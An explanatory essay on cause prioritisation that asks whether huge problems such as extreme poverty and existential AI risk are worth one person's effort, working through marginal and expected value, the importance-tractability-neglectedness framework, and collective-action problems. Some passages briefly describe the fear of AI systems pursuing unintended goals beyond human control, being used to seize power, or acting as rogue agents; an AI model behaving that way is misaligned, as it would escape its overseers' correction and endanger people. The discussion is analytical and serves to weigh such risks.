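# Why some global problems are beyond one person's power, and what that means for prioritising them

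## The argument that a problem is too big for one person

Cause prioritisation means comparing the world's problems to decide where limited money or working years would do the most good. People who practise it commonly rate a problem on three criteria, which the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts lists as importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how solvable the problem is) and neglectedness (how little anyone is already doing about it). A common objection to working on the highest-rated problems is that some are so large, or depend on the decisions of so few people, that one person seems unable to affect them.

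Suppose two people each have $5,000 to give away and a few years of working life to use as they choose. One of them, Ruth, wants to help reduce extreme poverty, which means living on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's international poverty line. The line is in 2021 dollars, adjusted for what money buys in each country. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people live below it, one in ten of the world's population. The Bank raised the line from $2.15 in June 2025, which added 125 million people to its count. As Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains, this increase did not mean the world had become poorer.

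Karl wants to work on the risk that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of a war that kills everyone. A nuclear war that killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people would not count as existential if the 80 million survivors rebuilt civilisation.

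People mainly fear that AI systems more capable than humans will pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody will be able to stop them, or that a small group will use such systems to build weapons or seize power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists expert estimates of the probability ranging from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and the question covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. Other estimates use different time frames and assumptions. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles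 Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

Suppose a friend of Karl's grants that the risk is real and still thinks he is wasting his time. The friend might argue like this:

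1. Nothing that one person does will settle whether the world solves this problem.
2. So one person's effort on it does almost no good.
3. Effort should go where it does good.
4. So that person should work on something else.

Few people would dispute that effort should go where it does good, and if Karl's effort really would do almost none, the advice to go elsewhere is sensible. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the inference from "he cannot settle it" to "he does almost no good".

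### Poverty is too big for one person as well

Ruth cannot solve her problem alone either. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), Roshni Sahoo, Stefan Wager and colleagues used household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's poor, to estimate that cash transfers could cut the poverty rate there from 13% to 1% for $211 billion a year. Ruth's $5,000 is about one part in 42 million of one year's cost. Extending the estimate to the whole world gives a cost of 0.28% of global GDP; Stanford Graduate School of Business gave a figure of roughly $318 billion a year for an earlier version of the calculation.

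Governments could do it for much less, about 0.08% of global GDP, if they could find every poor household and give each one exactly what it lacked. But they cannot observe what every household consumes, so they rely on rough signs such as what a house is made of. Inevitably, some of the money goes to people who are not poor, and some poor households get less than they need.

A much richer donor than Ruth would also fall short. 80,000 Hours puts overseas aid from all countries at less than $200 billion a year, which would not cover the cost for those 34 countries. Money is also not the only obstacle. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, looked at the 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% of their people by 2050. All but ten suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high levels of corruption, and a foreign donor cannot end a civil war by giving money.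 The number of extremely poor people did fall from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, but this was mostly not the work of donors. The World Bank's *Poverty* page attributes the fall largely to economic growth in East and South Asia.

So the friend's opening premise is as true of Ruth as of Karl, yet hardly anyone tells Ruth to give up. With $5,000 she could give thirteen people who now live on $2 a day an extra dollar a day for a year (leaving aside the cost of getting it to them). Or she could give to one of the charities that, on the estimates of the charity evaluator GiveWell, save a child's life for about $3,000. The thirteen people would be better off even though some 811 million others would be as poor as before. In Ruth's case, it is a mistake to infer that she can do almost no good because she cannot settle the whole problem.

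### Separable and lumpy goods

If size alone does not make Ruth's efforts futile, the friend needs another difference between Ruth's problem and Karl's. The most promising one is whether the benefit comes in parts or all at once. Relief from poverty is largely a separable good, which comes in units that are each complete without the others, such as one child protected from malaria. A lumpy good, such as a bridge, provides its whole benefit once enough people have contributed and none before then.

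Avoiding an AI catastrophe looks more like the bridge. If AI drives humanity extinct, Karl cannot save thirteen people while everyone else dies. The combined efforts of everyone working on the problem will either be enough or not, and in most scenarios Karl's work would not change the outcome. Ruth can reasonably expect her money to help someone, while Karl has to accept that his years of work may well change nothing. This is a disadvantage of working on AI risk, and it probably explains why people make the argument about AI risk and seldom about poverty.

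Karl's work may well change nothing, but that doesn't mean it does almost no good. When an outcome changes only in large steps, one person's contribution can still trigger a step, and nobody knows beforehand whose it will be. Karl's years of work give him a chance of making that difference. His friend is right if the chance is tiny and the benefit modest. But if the benefit would be enormous, the friend needs some estimate of how small the chance is, and the size of the problem alone doesn't provide one.

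The two labels also don't neatly divide work on poverty from work on AI. Some work on poverty is lumpy, because a peace agreement either holds or collapses, and a campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until the vote. Some work on AI is separable, such as a safeguard that stops one person from using a chatbot to plan a poisoning, which does good whether or not anyone solves the larger problem.

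### Measuring one person's effect

To put numbers on any of this, Ruth and Karl need three ideas that the friend's argument runs together.

Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of effort, rather than the total or average good. Suppose a clinic saves five lives by giving its first 100 doses of a vaccine to the people at greatest risk, and another 100 doses would save one more. The average across all 200 doses is three lives per hundred, but a donor deciding whether to pay for the second hundred should consider the one life they would save. Marginal value can be high when a problem is far from solved and low when it is nearly solved.

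A person's counterfactual difference is the difference between what happens when they act and what would have happened if they had done nothing. If Ruth pays $5,000 for a school roof and another donor would otherwise have given $4,000, her gift adds $1,000 to the roof. It also frees the other donor's $4,000 for other uses, which may be worth a lot or nothing. Similarly, if Karl takes a research post that the runner-up would have filled nine-tenths as well, his direct difference in that post is a tenth of the value of his work.

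Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 200 lives, with a 99% chance of saving nobody, has an expected value of two lives. This lets us compare lumpy goods with separable ones. If Karl's work lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by one in a billion, the expected value would be eight lives, before counting any future generations. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. It also doesn't follow that Karl ought to act on such odds, since a person might reasonably refuse to be guided by very small probabilities. But someone who says that Karl does almost no good in expectation has to defend an estimate of both how much his work lowers the risk and how many lives are at stake.

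### Four meanings of "intractable"

In conversation, people often make this argument by just saying the problem is "intractable". They use the word for at least four different complaints, not all of which lead to the friend's conclusion.

Saying that a problem is too big for one person can mean that nobody knows how to solve it. Ringing in the ears that no doctor can cure is one example. Another is guaranteeing that an AI system far more capable than people will keep to the goals its developers intended. According to 80,000 Hours, developers cannot directly specify how a modern system will behave, so they watch what it does and adjust the huge set of numbers inside it. But the lack of a known solution is a poor reason to avoid a problem, because research is how people find solutions. Doctors once had no cheap way to treat the dehydration that makes diarrhoea deadly. The physiologist Dr Nalin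 helped to develop oral rehydration therapy, and partly thanks to work of this kind, annual deaths from diarrhoea have fallen by 3 million over five decades. This is a favourable example, since plenty of research finds nothing.

A second complaint is that only a few actors can decide. When the lift breaks in a block of flats, the tenants may all want it mended, but only the landlord can order the repair. Similarly, a company's executives, and perhaps a government, decide whether it releases a powerful new AI system. There is some evidence that specialists see the problem this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts assigned the highest responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. They judged AI users and the general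 public the most vulnerable. But the experts were rating who ought to act, which does not show that nobody else can have any influence. Tenants can complain, organise or take the landlord to court, and Karl could work for a regulator. Ruth's problem also depends on the decisions of a few actors, since national governments make peace and manage public debt.

People also call a problem intractable when one person's share of it is negligible, as when someone picks up a single bottle from a littered beach. Ruth's $5,000 adds about one part in 40 million to the $211 billion given in overseas aid in a year. 80,000 Hours thinks that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means making systems follow the goals people intend and containing them if they do not. One more person adds a tenth of one per cent to a field of that size. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*,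 80,000 Hours gives a figure of a few thousand for the most important AI challenges taken more broadly. By this measure, AI risk is the more tractable of the two problems. People and dollars are different units, and a bigger share of the effort need not be a bigger share of the solution. Still, an objection to small shares as such applies more strongly to Ruth than to Karl.

The most damaging complaint for Karl is that nobody can tell which actions help. The parents of a withdrawn teenager may not know whether to press him to talk or leave him alone, and either could make things worse. AI researchers face much the same uncertainty about how fast AI should develop. Portfolio reported that when AI Impacts asked them which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. If Karl spends years campaigning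 for a slowdown, about a third of these researchers would expect better results from speeding up.

If Karl's work is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, its expected value is zero whether eight lives are at stake or 8 billion. This difficulty doesn't depend on the size of the problem, since it also arises with the teenager, who is only one boy. Nor does it affect every kind of work on AI equally. In the same survey, 72% of the researchers favoured more or much more AI safety research. Safety research therefore gives Karl an option with wider agreement behind it, although majority support for the research is not evidence that it will succeed.

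## What importance, tractability and neglectedness measure

People who compare causes systematically use "tractability" in a sense that matches none of those four complaints. They define it as a number, with matching definitions of importance and neglectedness. Multiplying the three numbers gives the good that one more dollar or one more year of work would do, which is the marginal value Ruth and Karl need to know.

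### Where the criteria came from

Importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) began as rules of thumb. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, developed them around 2013, according to *ITN framework* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. (Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.) GiveWell had until then concentrated on giving when it could be confident of the results, but it now wanted to consider political advocacy and scientific research as well, through a project called GiveWell Labs. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) planned to look for causes with high potential impact that few philanthropists already supported. In another post that year, it promised to weigh a cause's tractability and "room for more funding" as well as its importance. The project later became Open Philanthropy and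 is now Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note to Karnofsky's *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*.

At this stage the criteria had no numbers attached. In December 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived a formula for the value of research on a question of unknown difficulty. It had three terms: the benefit of a solution, how readily further work would find it, and 1 divided by the resources already spent. He noticed that these matched the existing criteria, and because he had not set out to reproduce them, he took the match as some evidence that they were sound. 80,000 Hours published its own version in 2016, calling importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

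### The formula

In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, each factor is a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Someone choosing a career can replace the dollar with a year of work.

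Calculus gives the same result and makes it clearer what each factor is. Suppose that solving the whole problem would do an amount of good I, that people have so far devoted resources R to it, and that those resources have solved a share p(R). The good done so far is I × p(R). The marginal value of another dollar is I × p′(R), where p′(R) is the extra share solved per extra dollar. To bring in percentages, we use the natural logarithm of R, written ln R, which goes up by about 0.01 whenever R goes up by 1%, however large R is. One extra dollar raises ln R by about 1/R. So:

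I × p′(R) = I × [dp/d(ln R)] × (1/R)

Here I is importance. The term in square brackets is tractability, the share of the problem solved for a given proportional increase in resources. The last term, 1/R, is neglectedness, which is large when R is small.

Suppose Ruth is choosing between two diseases, one common and one rare. All the numbers are invented.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
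| Healthy years gained if solved | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Current spending | $100 million | $2 million |
| Cost of increasing spending by 1% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Share solved by that 1% increase | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Healthy years gained by that increase | 1,000 | 50 |
| Cost per healthy year | $1,000 | $400 |

The rare disease is a tenth as important and half as tractable, but fifty times as neglected. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.5 by 50 gives 2.5, which matches the bottom row, where Ruth's dollar buys two and a half times as much health if she gives it to the rare disease.

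### Counting neglectedness twice

In ordinary speech, a tractable problem is one that is easy to make progress on. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, written for a general audience, uses roughly this wording. But a problem may be easy to make progress on because hardly anyone has worked on it, so the everyday meaning of "tractable" already includes neglectedness.

Suppose Ruth asks how much of each of her two diseases another $1 million would solve. The answer is 0.1% for the common disease and, if returns hold steady over that range, 2.5% for the rare one, so the rare disease looks 25 times as tractable. Most of that advantage comes from its tiny budget. If she then multiplies by 50 for neglectedness, she counts the budget twice. After multiplying by 0.1 for importance, she will conclude that the rare disease is 125 times as good a choice, when it is only 2.5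 times as good.

Robert Wiblin (2016) warned about such overlaps in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*. A cause can remain tractable or important because people have neglected it. Ruth can avoid the mistake by always asking about percentage increases. She could equally well estimate the share solved per dollar and drop neglectedness as a separate factor, as a commenter on Wiblin's post suggested.

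### Why one person doesn't have to solve the problem

All three factors describe a problem given the effort people are already putting into it. Importance is the value of a complete solution, but the formula uses it only to work out what a small step is worth, just as a shopper can use a price per kilo to work out the price of one apple. A person can therefore achieve some of that value without solving the whole problem. 80,000 Hours measures tractability as the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. This expresses how quickly progress responds to money, and doesn't assume that one person will double the world's spending on a disease.

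The friend's opening premise, that nothing Karl does will settle the matter, is not part of this calculation. A very large problem scores higher on importance, and it scores lower on tractability only if the same percentage increase in resources would solve a smaller share of it.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times better, adds the scores, and uses a table to convert the total into one person's effect. At 28 points, the highest total in the table, an extra person lowers existential risk by 0.001%, or one part in 100,000. At 20 points the figure is one part in a billion, which 80,000 Hours treats as equal to saving two lives a year. It calls these conversions extremely approximate and advises against relying on them. Still, an extra worker has almost no chance of settling even a problem with the highest total.

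The factors describe the present, so they change as other people act. For example, 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, and other organisations have since taken most of those opportunities, and today's cheapest life-saving programmes cost about ten times as much per life. The vaccines work as well as they did before, but donors now have to look elsewhere for a place to put the next dollar.

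### Logarithmic returns

In the formula, neglectedness is 1/R, so a problem with ten times the funding gets a tenth of the score. Whether this penalty is right depends on how quickly progress slows as funding grows.

As Fin Moorhouse (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, importance, tractability and neglectedness are defined so that they multiply to give marginal value, whatever the pattern of progress. To predict anything, we have to add an assumption, usually that importance and tractability stay the same as resources grow. Progress then rises with the logarithm of resources, so every doubling solves the same further share of the problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of one problem that receives $1 billion a year and another that receives $10 billion. If a doubling would solve 10% of either, that 10% costs $1 billion for the first and $10 billion for the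 second, so a dollar solves ten times as large a share of the first problem.

Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that we should expect this pattern wherever an area contains many separate problems of very different difficulty, as a field of research does. Suppose a field has ten questions that cost about $1,000 each to answer, ten that cost $10,000 each and ten that cost $100,000 each. If researchers take the easiest first, they spend $10,000 on the first ten, $100,000 on the next ten and $1 million on the last ten. Each tenfold increase in spending answers another ten questions. If the hard questions are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, each tenfold increase also does about the same amount of good.

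This argument assumes that the difficulty of problems varies fairly smoothly over several powers of ten, and that the benefit of solving a problem doesn't depend much on how hard it is. It also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others, because then progress would come mostly in one jump.

Researchers also can't always tell which questions are easiest. Cotton-Barratt therefore worked out what would happen if they knew nothing and divided their resources equally among all the unsolved problems. He took 100 problems of equal benefit, the first costing 1 unit and each of the others 5% more than the one before. The hardest costs 125 units, and all 100 together cost about 2,610. (His own total, 2,484, leaves out the last problem.)

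The researchers have solved 16 problems after 200 units, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit should achieve a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200, but in the example it achieves about a quarter as much. Its value should halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but it falls only by a factor of about 1.4. Returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns would because each solved problem leaves more resources for the rest. With 200 problems instead of 100, the value falls by a factor of 1.9, much closer to the predicted 2. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the discrepancy is mainly a quirk of the model, because further work raises new questions in most real fields.

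The fit is better if the researchers solve the same hundred problems in order of difficulty. Then 500 units pay for solving 66 problems, 1,000 for 80 and 2,000 for 94, so each doubling adds 14. But the pattern fails at both ends. The first 10 units pay for eight problems and the next 10 for six, so returns barely diminish at the start. Doubling the budget from 2,000 units to 4,000 pays for only the last six problems and leaves a lot of money unspent.

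Some evidence suggests that real fields behave like this. If resources grow by a steady percentage each year and returns are logarithmic, progress should be steady rather than accelerating. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt notes that US regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate, although the resources going into drug research grew exponentially. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported something similar for first-rate scientific discoveries. Neither finding proves that the easy discoveries have run out, and Cotton-Barratt says there may be other reasons drug approvals haven't sped up. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. The pattern was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in young ones, where returns diminish more slowly. If so, the usual assumption of logarithmic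 returns may understate the value of adding people to a young field that has already grown quickly.

Some work doesn't have diminishing returns. Moorhouse observes that as long as very many people are extremely poor, the next 1% of progress in giving them cash is worth about as much as the last 1%, and costs about as much. If other donors doubled their cash transfers tomorrow, Ruth's dollar a day for thirteen people would do almost as much good as before, even though cash transfers would be only half as neglected. In the formula, tractability would double to offset the fall in neglectedness. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) has a version of the formula that deals with such cases more directly. According to the EA Forum, it replaces neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how the work already under way affects the value of more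 work, whether returns are falling, constant or rising.

### How much tractability can vary

Karl's friend could use the formula to restate his objection. He might agree that AI risk is important and that few people work on it, but say it is too intractable for the other factors to matter.

Thomas Kwa argued in 2022 that most problems worth considering lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. *ITN 201*, a post for effective altruists by Lizka, summarises the reasoning, which assumes that returns are logarithmic. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a baseline problem would solve 10% of it. A problem one-tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to get equally far. Kwa thinks that few solvable problems are this hard. With a thousand times today's resources, people would probably have much better than a 10% chance of starting a colony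 on Mars, or of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim in mathematics. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable as the baseline, but such opportunities are rare among problems that are also important and neglected. So for most problems, a doubling should solve between 1% and 100% of the problem.

The scoring table at 80,000 Hours allows a much wider range, from 0.01% to 100%. But in 2014 Cotton-Barratt had already reached a view close to Kwa's. In his model, if a problem may well be solvable and might turn out to be easy, tractability depends on the logarithm of how much more work it might need. Even a large error in estimating the remaining work would then rarely change the tractability estimate by more than a factor of about ten.

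Suppose that one problem is 1,000 times as important as another and just as neglected. If Kwa is right, it can be at most about 100 times less tractable, so an extra dollar would still do at least about ten times as much good there. To reverse the comparison, the friend would have to show that the more important problem is an exception to Kwa's rule.

The argument has exceptions. Some problems may be impossible to solve, like building a perpetual motion machine. For others, nobody knows how to begin, so a thousand times the money might achieve nothing. The argument also assumes logarithmic returns, and it doesn't address the worry that work on AI risk may do as much harm as good.

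Lizka adds that a method may be able to solve only part of a problem, however much money it receives. She doubts, for instance, that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable to about zero. Someone who assumes that each doubling of such research removes another 10% of the risk would therefore overrate the research.

People can also misuse Kwa's rule to make almost any cause look better. In Lizka's example, a project aims to vaccinate 100 people. Its supporters then redefine the goal to include another 100,000 people in an active war zone, whom they have almost no way of reaching. The goal is now about 1,000 times as important, and hardly anyone is working on it. If the supporters also assume that tractability has fallen by at most a factor of 100, the project looks ten times better, although the money will still vaccinate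 only the same 100 people. Lizka recommends measuring the importance of only the part of a problem that present methods could plausibly solve. For Karl, this means judging safety research by the share of AI risk it could remove.

### Is neglectedness good evidence?

Neglectedness has attracted more criticism than the other two factors. In *Against neglectedness* (2017), a forum user called Arepo complains that "percentage increase in resources" cancels out of the formula, so any other quantity would have worked as well. This is true, but the factor can still be useful, because splitting a quantity up helps when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. A driver can work out the length of a journey by multiplying miles per hour by hours, and the hours cancel too. Ruth may well find it easier to look up what people spend on a disease and guess what doubling it would achieve than to guess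 what one more dollar would do.

Arepo makes a stronger case that a small budget is weak evidence. An entrepreneur wouldn't avoid a market just because investors had put a lot of money into it. Yet 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change listed the US government's spending of roughly $8 billion a year on the problem as an argument against working on it. Arepo thinks even a brief look at what a field needs would be better evidence than its budget. Arepo also thinks some people are so much better suited to one cause than another that their fit could outweigh any effect of crowding.

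80,000 Hours agrees that neglectedness is a good sign only if other people are neglecting the problem for bad reasons, and recommends asking whether markets, governments or other donors are likely to solve it anyway. One bad reason is that most people care too little about those who would benefit, which 80,000 Hours thinks is true of future generations. So if Ruth finds that a disease has a small budget, she should try to find out why. The small budget is an encouraging sign if the reason is that the patients are poor and far away, but not if it is that every treatment has failed. The framework also allows for personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference.

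Arepo also points out that the formula fails when nobody has spent anything on a problem, because any gift is then an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

A more common error is to define a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when judging its neglectedness. Lizka gives the example of "improving institutional decision-making". Someone might estimate how much better the world would be if its main institutions made saner decisions, but then count only the people who describe their work by that phrase, leaving out everyone else who already helps those institutions decide well. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort, because indirect effort is hard to measure, but corrects for this under tractability. For example, most progress against ageing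 probably comes from general medical research, so doubling the small budget for anti-ageing research would solve less of the problem than the budget's size suggests.

### When the first dollars achieve nothing

Some efforts aim at a lumpy good, such as a vaccine, which protects nobody until it has passed all three trials. In other cases, returns rise for a while because the first people in a field have to identify the easy opportunities before anyone can take them. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns across broad areas but accepts that returns can increase within an organisation, or while fewer than about 100 people are working on an issue.

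*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) argues that this doesn't refute the framework, because p(R) can have any shape, including one that stays flat up to a threshold and then climbs. That is mathematically correct, but on the flat part p′(R) is zero, so the formula assigns no value to the first dollars, even though nobody can reach the threshold without them. A donor who used the formula to judge each dollar separately would never start giving. The post accepts that people should try to predict the whole curve but says they rarely know enough to do so. A donor who knows roughly where the threshold is should compare the cost of reaching it with the value of what lies beyond it.

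80,000 Hours uses expected value when nobody knows where the threshold is, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem scores the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. For all-or-nothing problems, Moorhouse suggests setting the three factors aside and directly estimating the value of a solution and the chance that the extra effort brings it about.

His other reason for caution is that the factors may depend on one another. For example, a box might contain one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000, but a solver has less than a 0.1% chance of finishing it in an hour. The other pays $1, and almost anyone can solve it in that time. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about one half, so multiplying the averages gives a value of about $250 for an hour's work. The hour is actually worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle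 that hardly anyone can solve. Similarly, if AI is dangerous mainly in cases where it is also very hard to control, multiplying the problem's average importance by its average tractability will overstate the value of Karl's work.

### When a direct estimate is better

The three factors are used to estimate what an extra dollar would do. Where good studies have already measured this, there is little reason to estimate it from the factors. 80,000 Hours agrees that comparing cost-effectiveness directly is sensible when the data exist and the benefits are of the same kind. It designed its framework for cases where such data are lacking, such as political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions. In *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, Michael Plant (2019) quotes defenders who call the framework "simply a heuristic" and accept that causes it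 ranks low may contain outstanding opportunities.

Wiblin gives two further reasons for using several criteria when information is scarce. A serious mistake about one criterion is less likely to ruin the whole assessment, and research goes faster when it doesn't have to wait for a convincing estimate of cost-effectiveness. The speed is a real advantage, but the protection against mistakes is weaker when the factors are multiplied. If the estimate of tractability is a hundred times too high, the final answer will be too.

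Ruth can mostly do without the framework when she chooses between health charities, because GiveWell has already estimated what they achieve with a donor's money. Karl has no comparable estimates for AI safety research, so he needs the framework more, but he also has less reason to trust it. Lizka finds it most useful for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, which are also the problems most likely to have direct estimates. 80,000 Hours is cautious about its own scores too, and treats a three-point gap between two problems as a close call even though it represents a thirtyfold difference in the good an extra person would do.

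## When one person's action makes little difference, and when it only seems to

Sometimes one more contribution achieves nothing, or almost nothing, however much good all the contributions do together. If Karl's friend could show that work on AI risk is like this, his argument would be much stronger than one about the problem's size. This happens for seven common reasons. The benefit may come only in large steps, or the system may have slack. Someone else may have been about to do the same thing, or the project may be too small to achieve anything yet. The result may depend on the weakest participant, on the single best effort, or on several actors all holding back. Any of these can make effort useless on a small problem as well as a large one. But people misjudge small contributions in predictable ways, so some effort that looks useless does make a difference.

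### Free-riding

The best-known account of why individuals do so little for large groups is mainly about selfishness. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group will not work for their common interest unless someone forces them to or gives them a special incentive. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". It concerns public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for them.

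Suppose 1,000 households live beside a river, and every $100 they spend on flood defences prevents $500 of damage, spread evenly among them. A household that pays $100 saves itself 50 cents. If all of them pay, each spends $100 and avoids $500 of damage, but each would do better still by free-riding, which means keeping its money while the others pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, where each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but if none of them cooperate, they all end up worse off than if they all had.

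A household that cared about its neighbours as much as itself would gladly pay the $100, because it prevents $500 of damage. So free-riding explains why people don't contribute, but it is no reason to think a contribution would do little good. Ruth expects nothing back from her gift and isn't tempted to free-ride. If other people's free-riding leaves work on poverty short of money, her gift probably does more good, because the best opportunities still need funding.

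Olson thought that even altruists would hold back if their efforts had no perceptible effect. He called a group latent if any member could withhold a contribution without a noticeable effect. He called a group privileged if a member would gain enough from the good to pay for all of it alone, as Wikisum's *Olson* explains. But an effect that nobody notices can still be worth having. No household on the river would notice an extra 50 cents, but the $100 still prevents $500 of damage. An altruist has a reason to hold back only if the contribution does too little good in total.

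Olson may also have been too pessimistic about how people behave. According to *Researchers refute theory of collective (non-)action* (2019), German economists led by Joachim Weimann tested his theory in the largest laboratory experiment economists had ever run, and their results contradicted it. But contributing in a laboratory is much easier than giving up years of one's career, so Olson could still be right about harder cases.

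### Lumpy goods and slack

A perfect altruist has no reason to free-ride but can still waste effort on a lumpy good. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* describes lumpy goods as having critical zones, inside which every contribution makes a difference and outside which none does. A contribution is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. Under majority rule, for example, a vote is pivotal only if the result is decided by a single vote. Similarly, factory farms don't cut production every time somebody eats less meat.

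One person's contribution to a lumpy good has a realistic chance of making a difference only if the total could plausibly be close to one of the steps. If polls give one candidate more than a 99% chance of winning a state, a voter there can be fairly sure that the result won't be close. Many philosophers think that even a small chance of making the difference can justify contributing when enough is at stake, but critics reply that the chance is usually too small.

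Slack is a reserve that absorbs small changes before they affect anyone. Suppose a blood bank collects 1,000 pints of a common blood type each week, hospitals use 900, and the rest expire. If one donor stays home, the bank has 999 pints and every patient still gets blood. So a donor could ask whether anyone would go without blood if their pint were missing.

Each pint matters more as the reserve shrinks. Once a hundred donors have stopped giving, the next missing pint may delay somebody's operation. A bad accident could also use up all 1,000 pints in one week, so even a pint that will probably expire has some value as insurance, though less than one that a patient is waiting for.

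One defence of contributing when a contribution has almost no chance of changing the result depends on a dispute in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Under causal decision theory, the rational act is the one that would bring about the best results, while under evidential decision theory it is the one that gives the best evidence that good results will follow.

The two theories can lead to different choices when people decide alike without influencing each other. Suppose two strangers who think in similar ways sit in separate rooms, each with $1,000 on the table. Each may take the money or leave it, and each gets a further $1 million if the other leaves theirs. On the causal theory, both should take the $1,000, because taking it doesn't affect the other's choice. On the evidential theory, leaving the money is some evidence that the other person will leave theirs too.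 If c is the chance that both make the same choice, leaving the money has an expected value of $1,000,000 × c, and taking it has an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − c), so leaving it is better whenever c is above 50.05%.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* applies this to voting. A voter in a safe state may be similar enough to other voters that her decision to vote is evidence that they will vote too. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, but the counterfactual difference Ruth and Karl want to measure is causal, and her vote in a safe state is still very unlikely to make that kind of difference.

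### When someone else would have done it

A person's effort also makes little difference if someone else would have done the same thing, as the runner-up for Karl's research post would have. But there isn't always a runner-up. If a hospital has ten nursing posts and only seven qualified applicants, an eighth applicant fills a post that would have stayed empty, so all of that nurse's work there is extra. How much difference a person makes depends on what would have happened to the post, or to the bill, if they had not come forward.

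A replaceable worker can still do good, because the runner-up for the job will go and do something else. Suppose two nurses want the same hospital post. The successful one's work there is worth 100 units of health a year, and the runner-up's would have been worth 90. The runner-up instead goes to a rural clinic that couldn't find a nurse, and does work there worth 60. By taking the hospital post, the first nurse adds 10 units a year at the hospital and 60 at the clinic, minus the good she would have done in another job. If the runner-up had displaced another nurse instead of filling an empty post, we would also have to count the effects of that nurse's next move, and so on until somebody in the chain filled an empty post or left nursing.

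Even when somebody else would eventually have done the same work, doing it sooner can save many lives. If a laboratory finds a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, and a rival would have found it two years later, the first laboratory has saved 20,000 lives, though this is far fewer than the drug will save in total.

### Minimum scale

Some projects achieve nothing below a certain size, but above it every extra dollar helps. A rural clinic needs a building, a nurse and a fridge for its vaccines before it can treat anyone. Suppose these cost $40,000, and each patient then costs $10 to treat. If Ruth gives $5,000 to a clinic that has already opened, it can treat another 500 patients. If she gives it to a clinic whose fundraising stalls at $30,000, that clinic treats nobody. So she needs to know whether the project has passed its minimum and, if it hasn't, whether other donors will give the rest.

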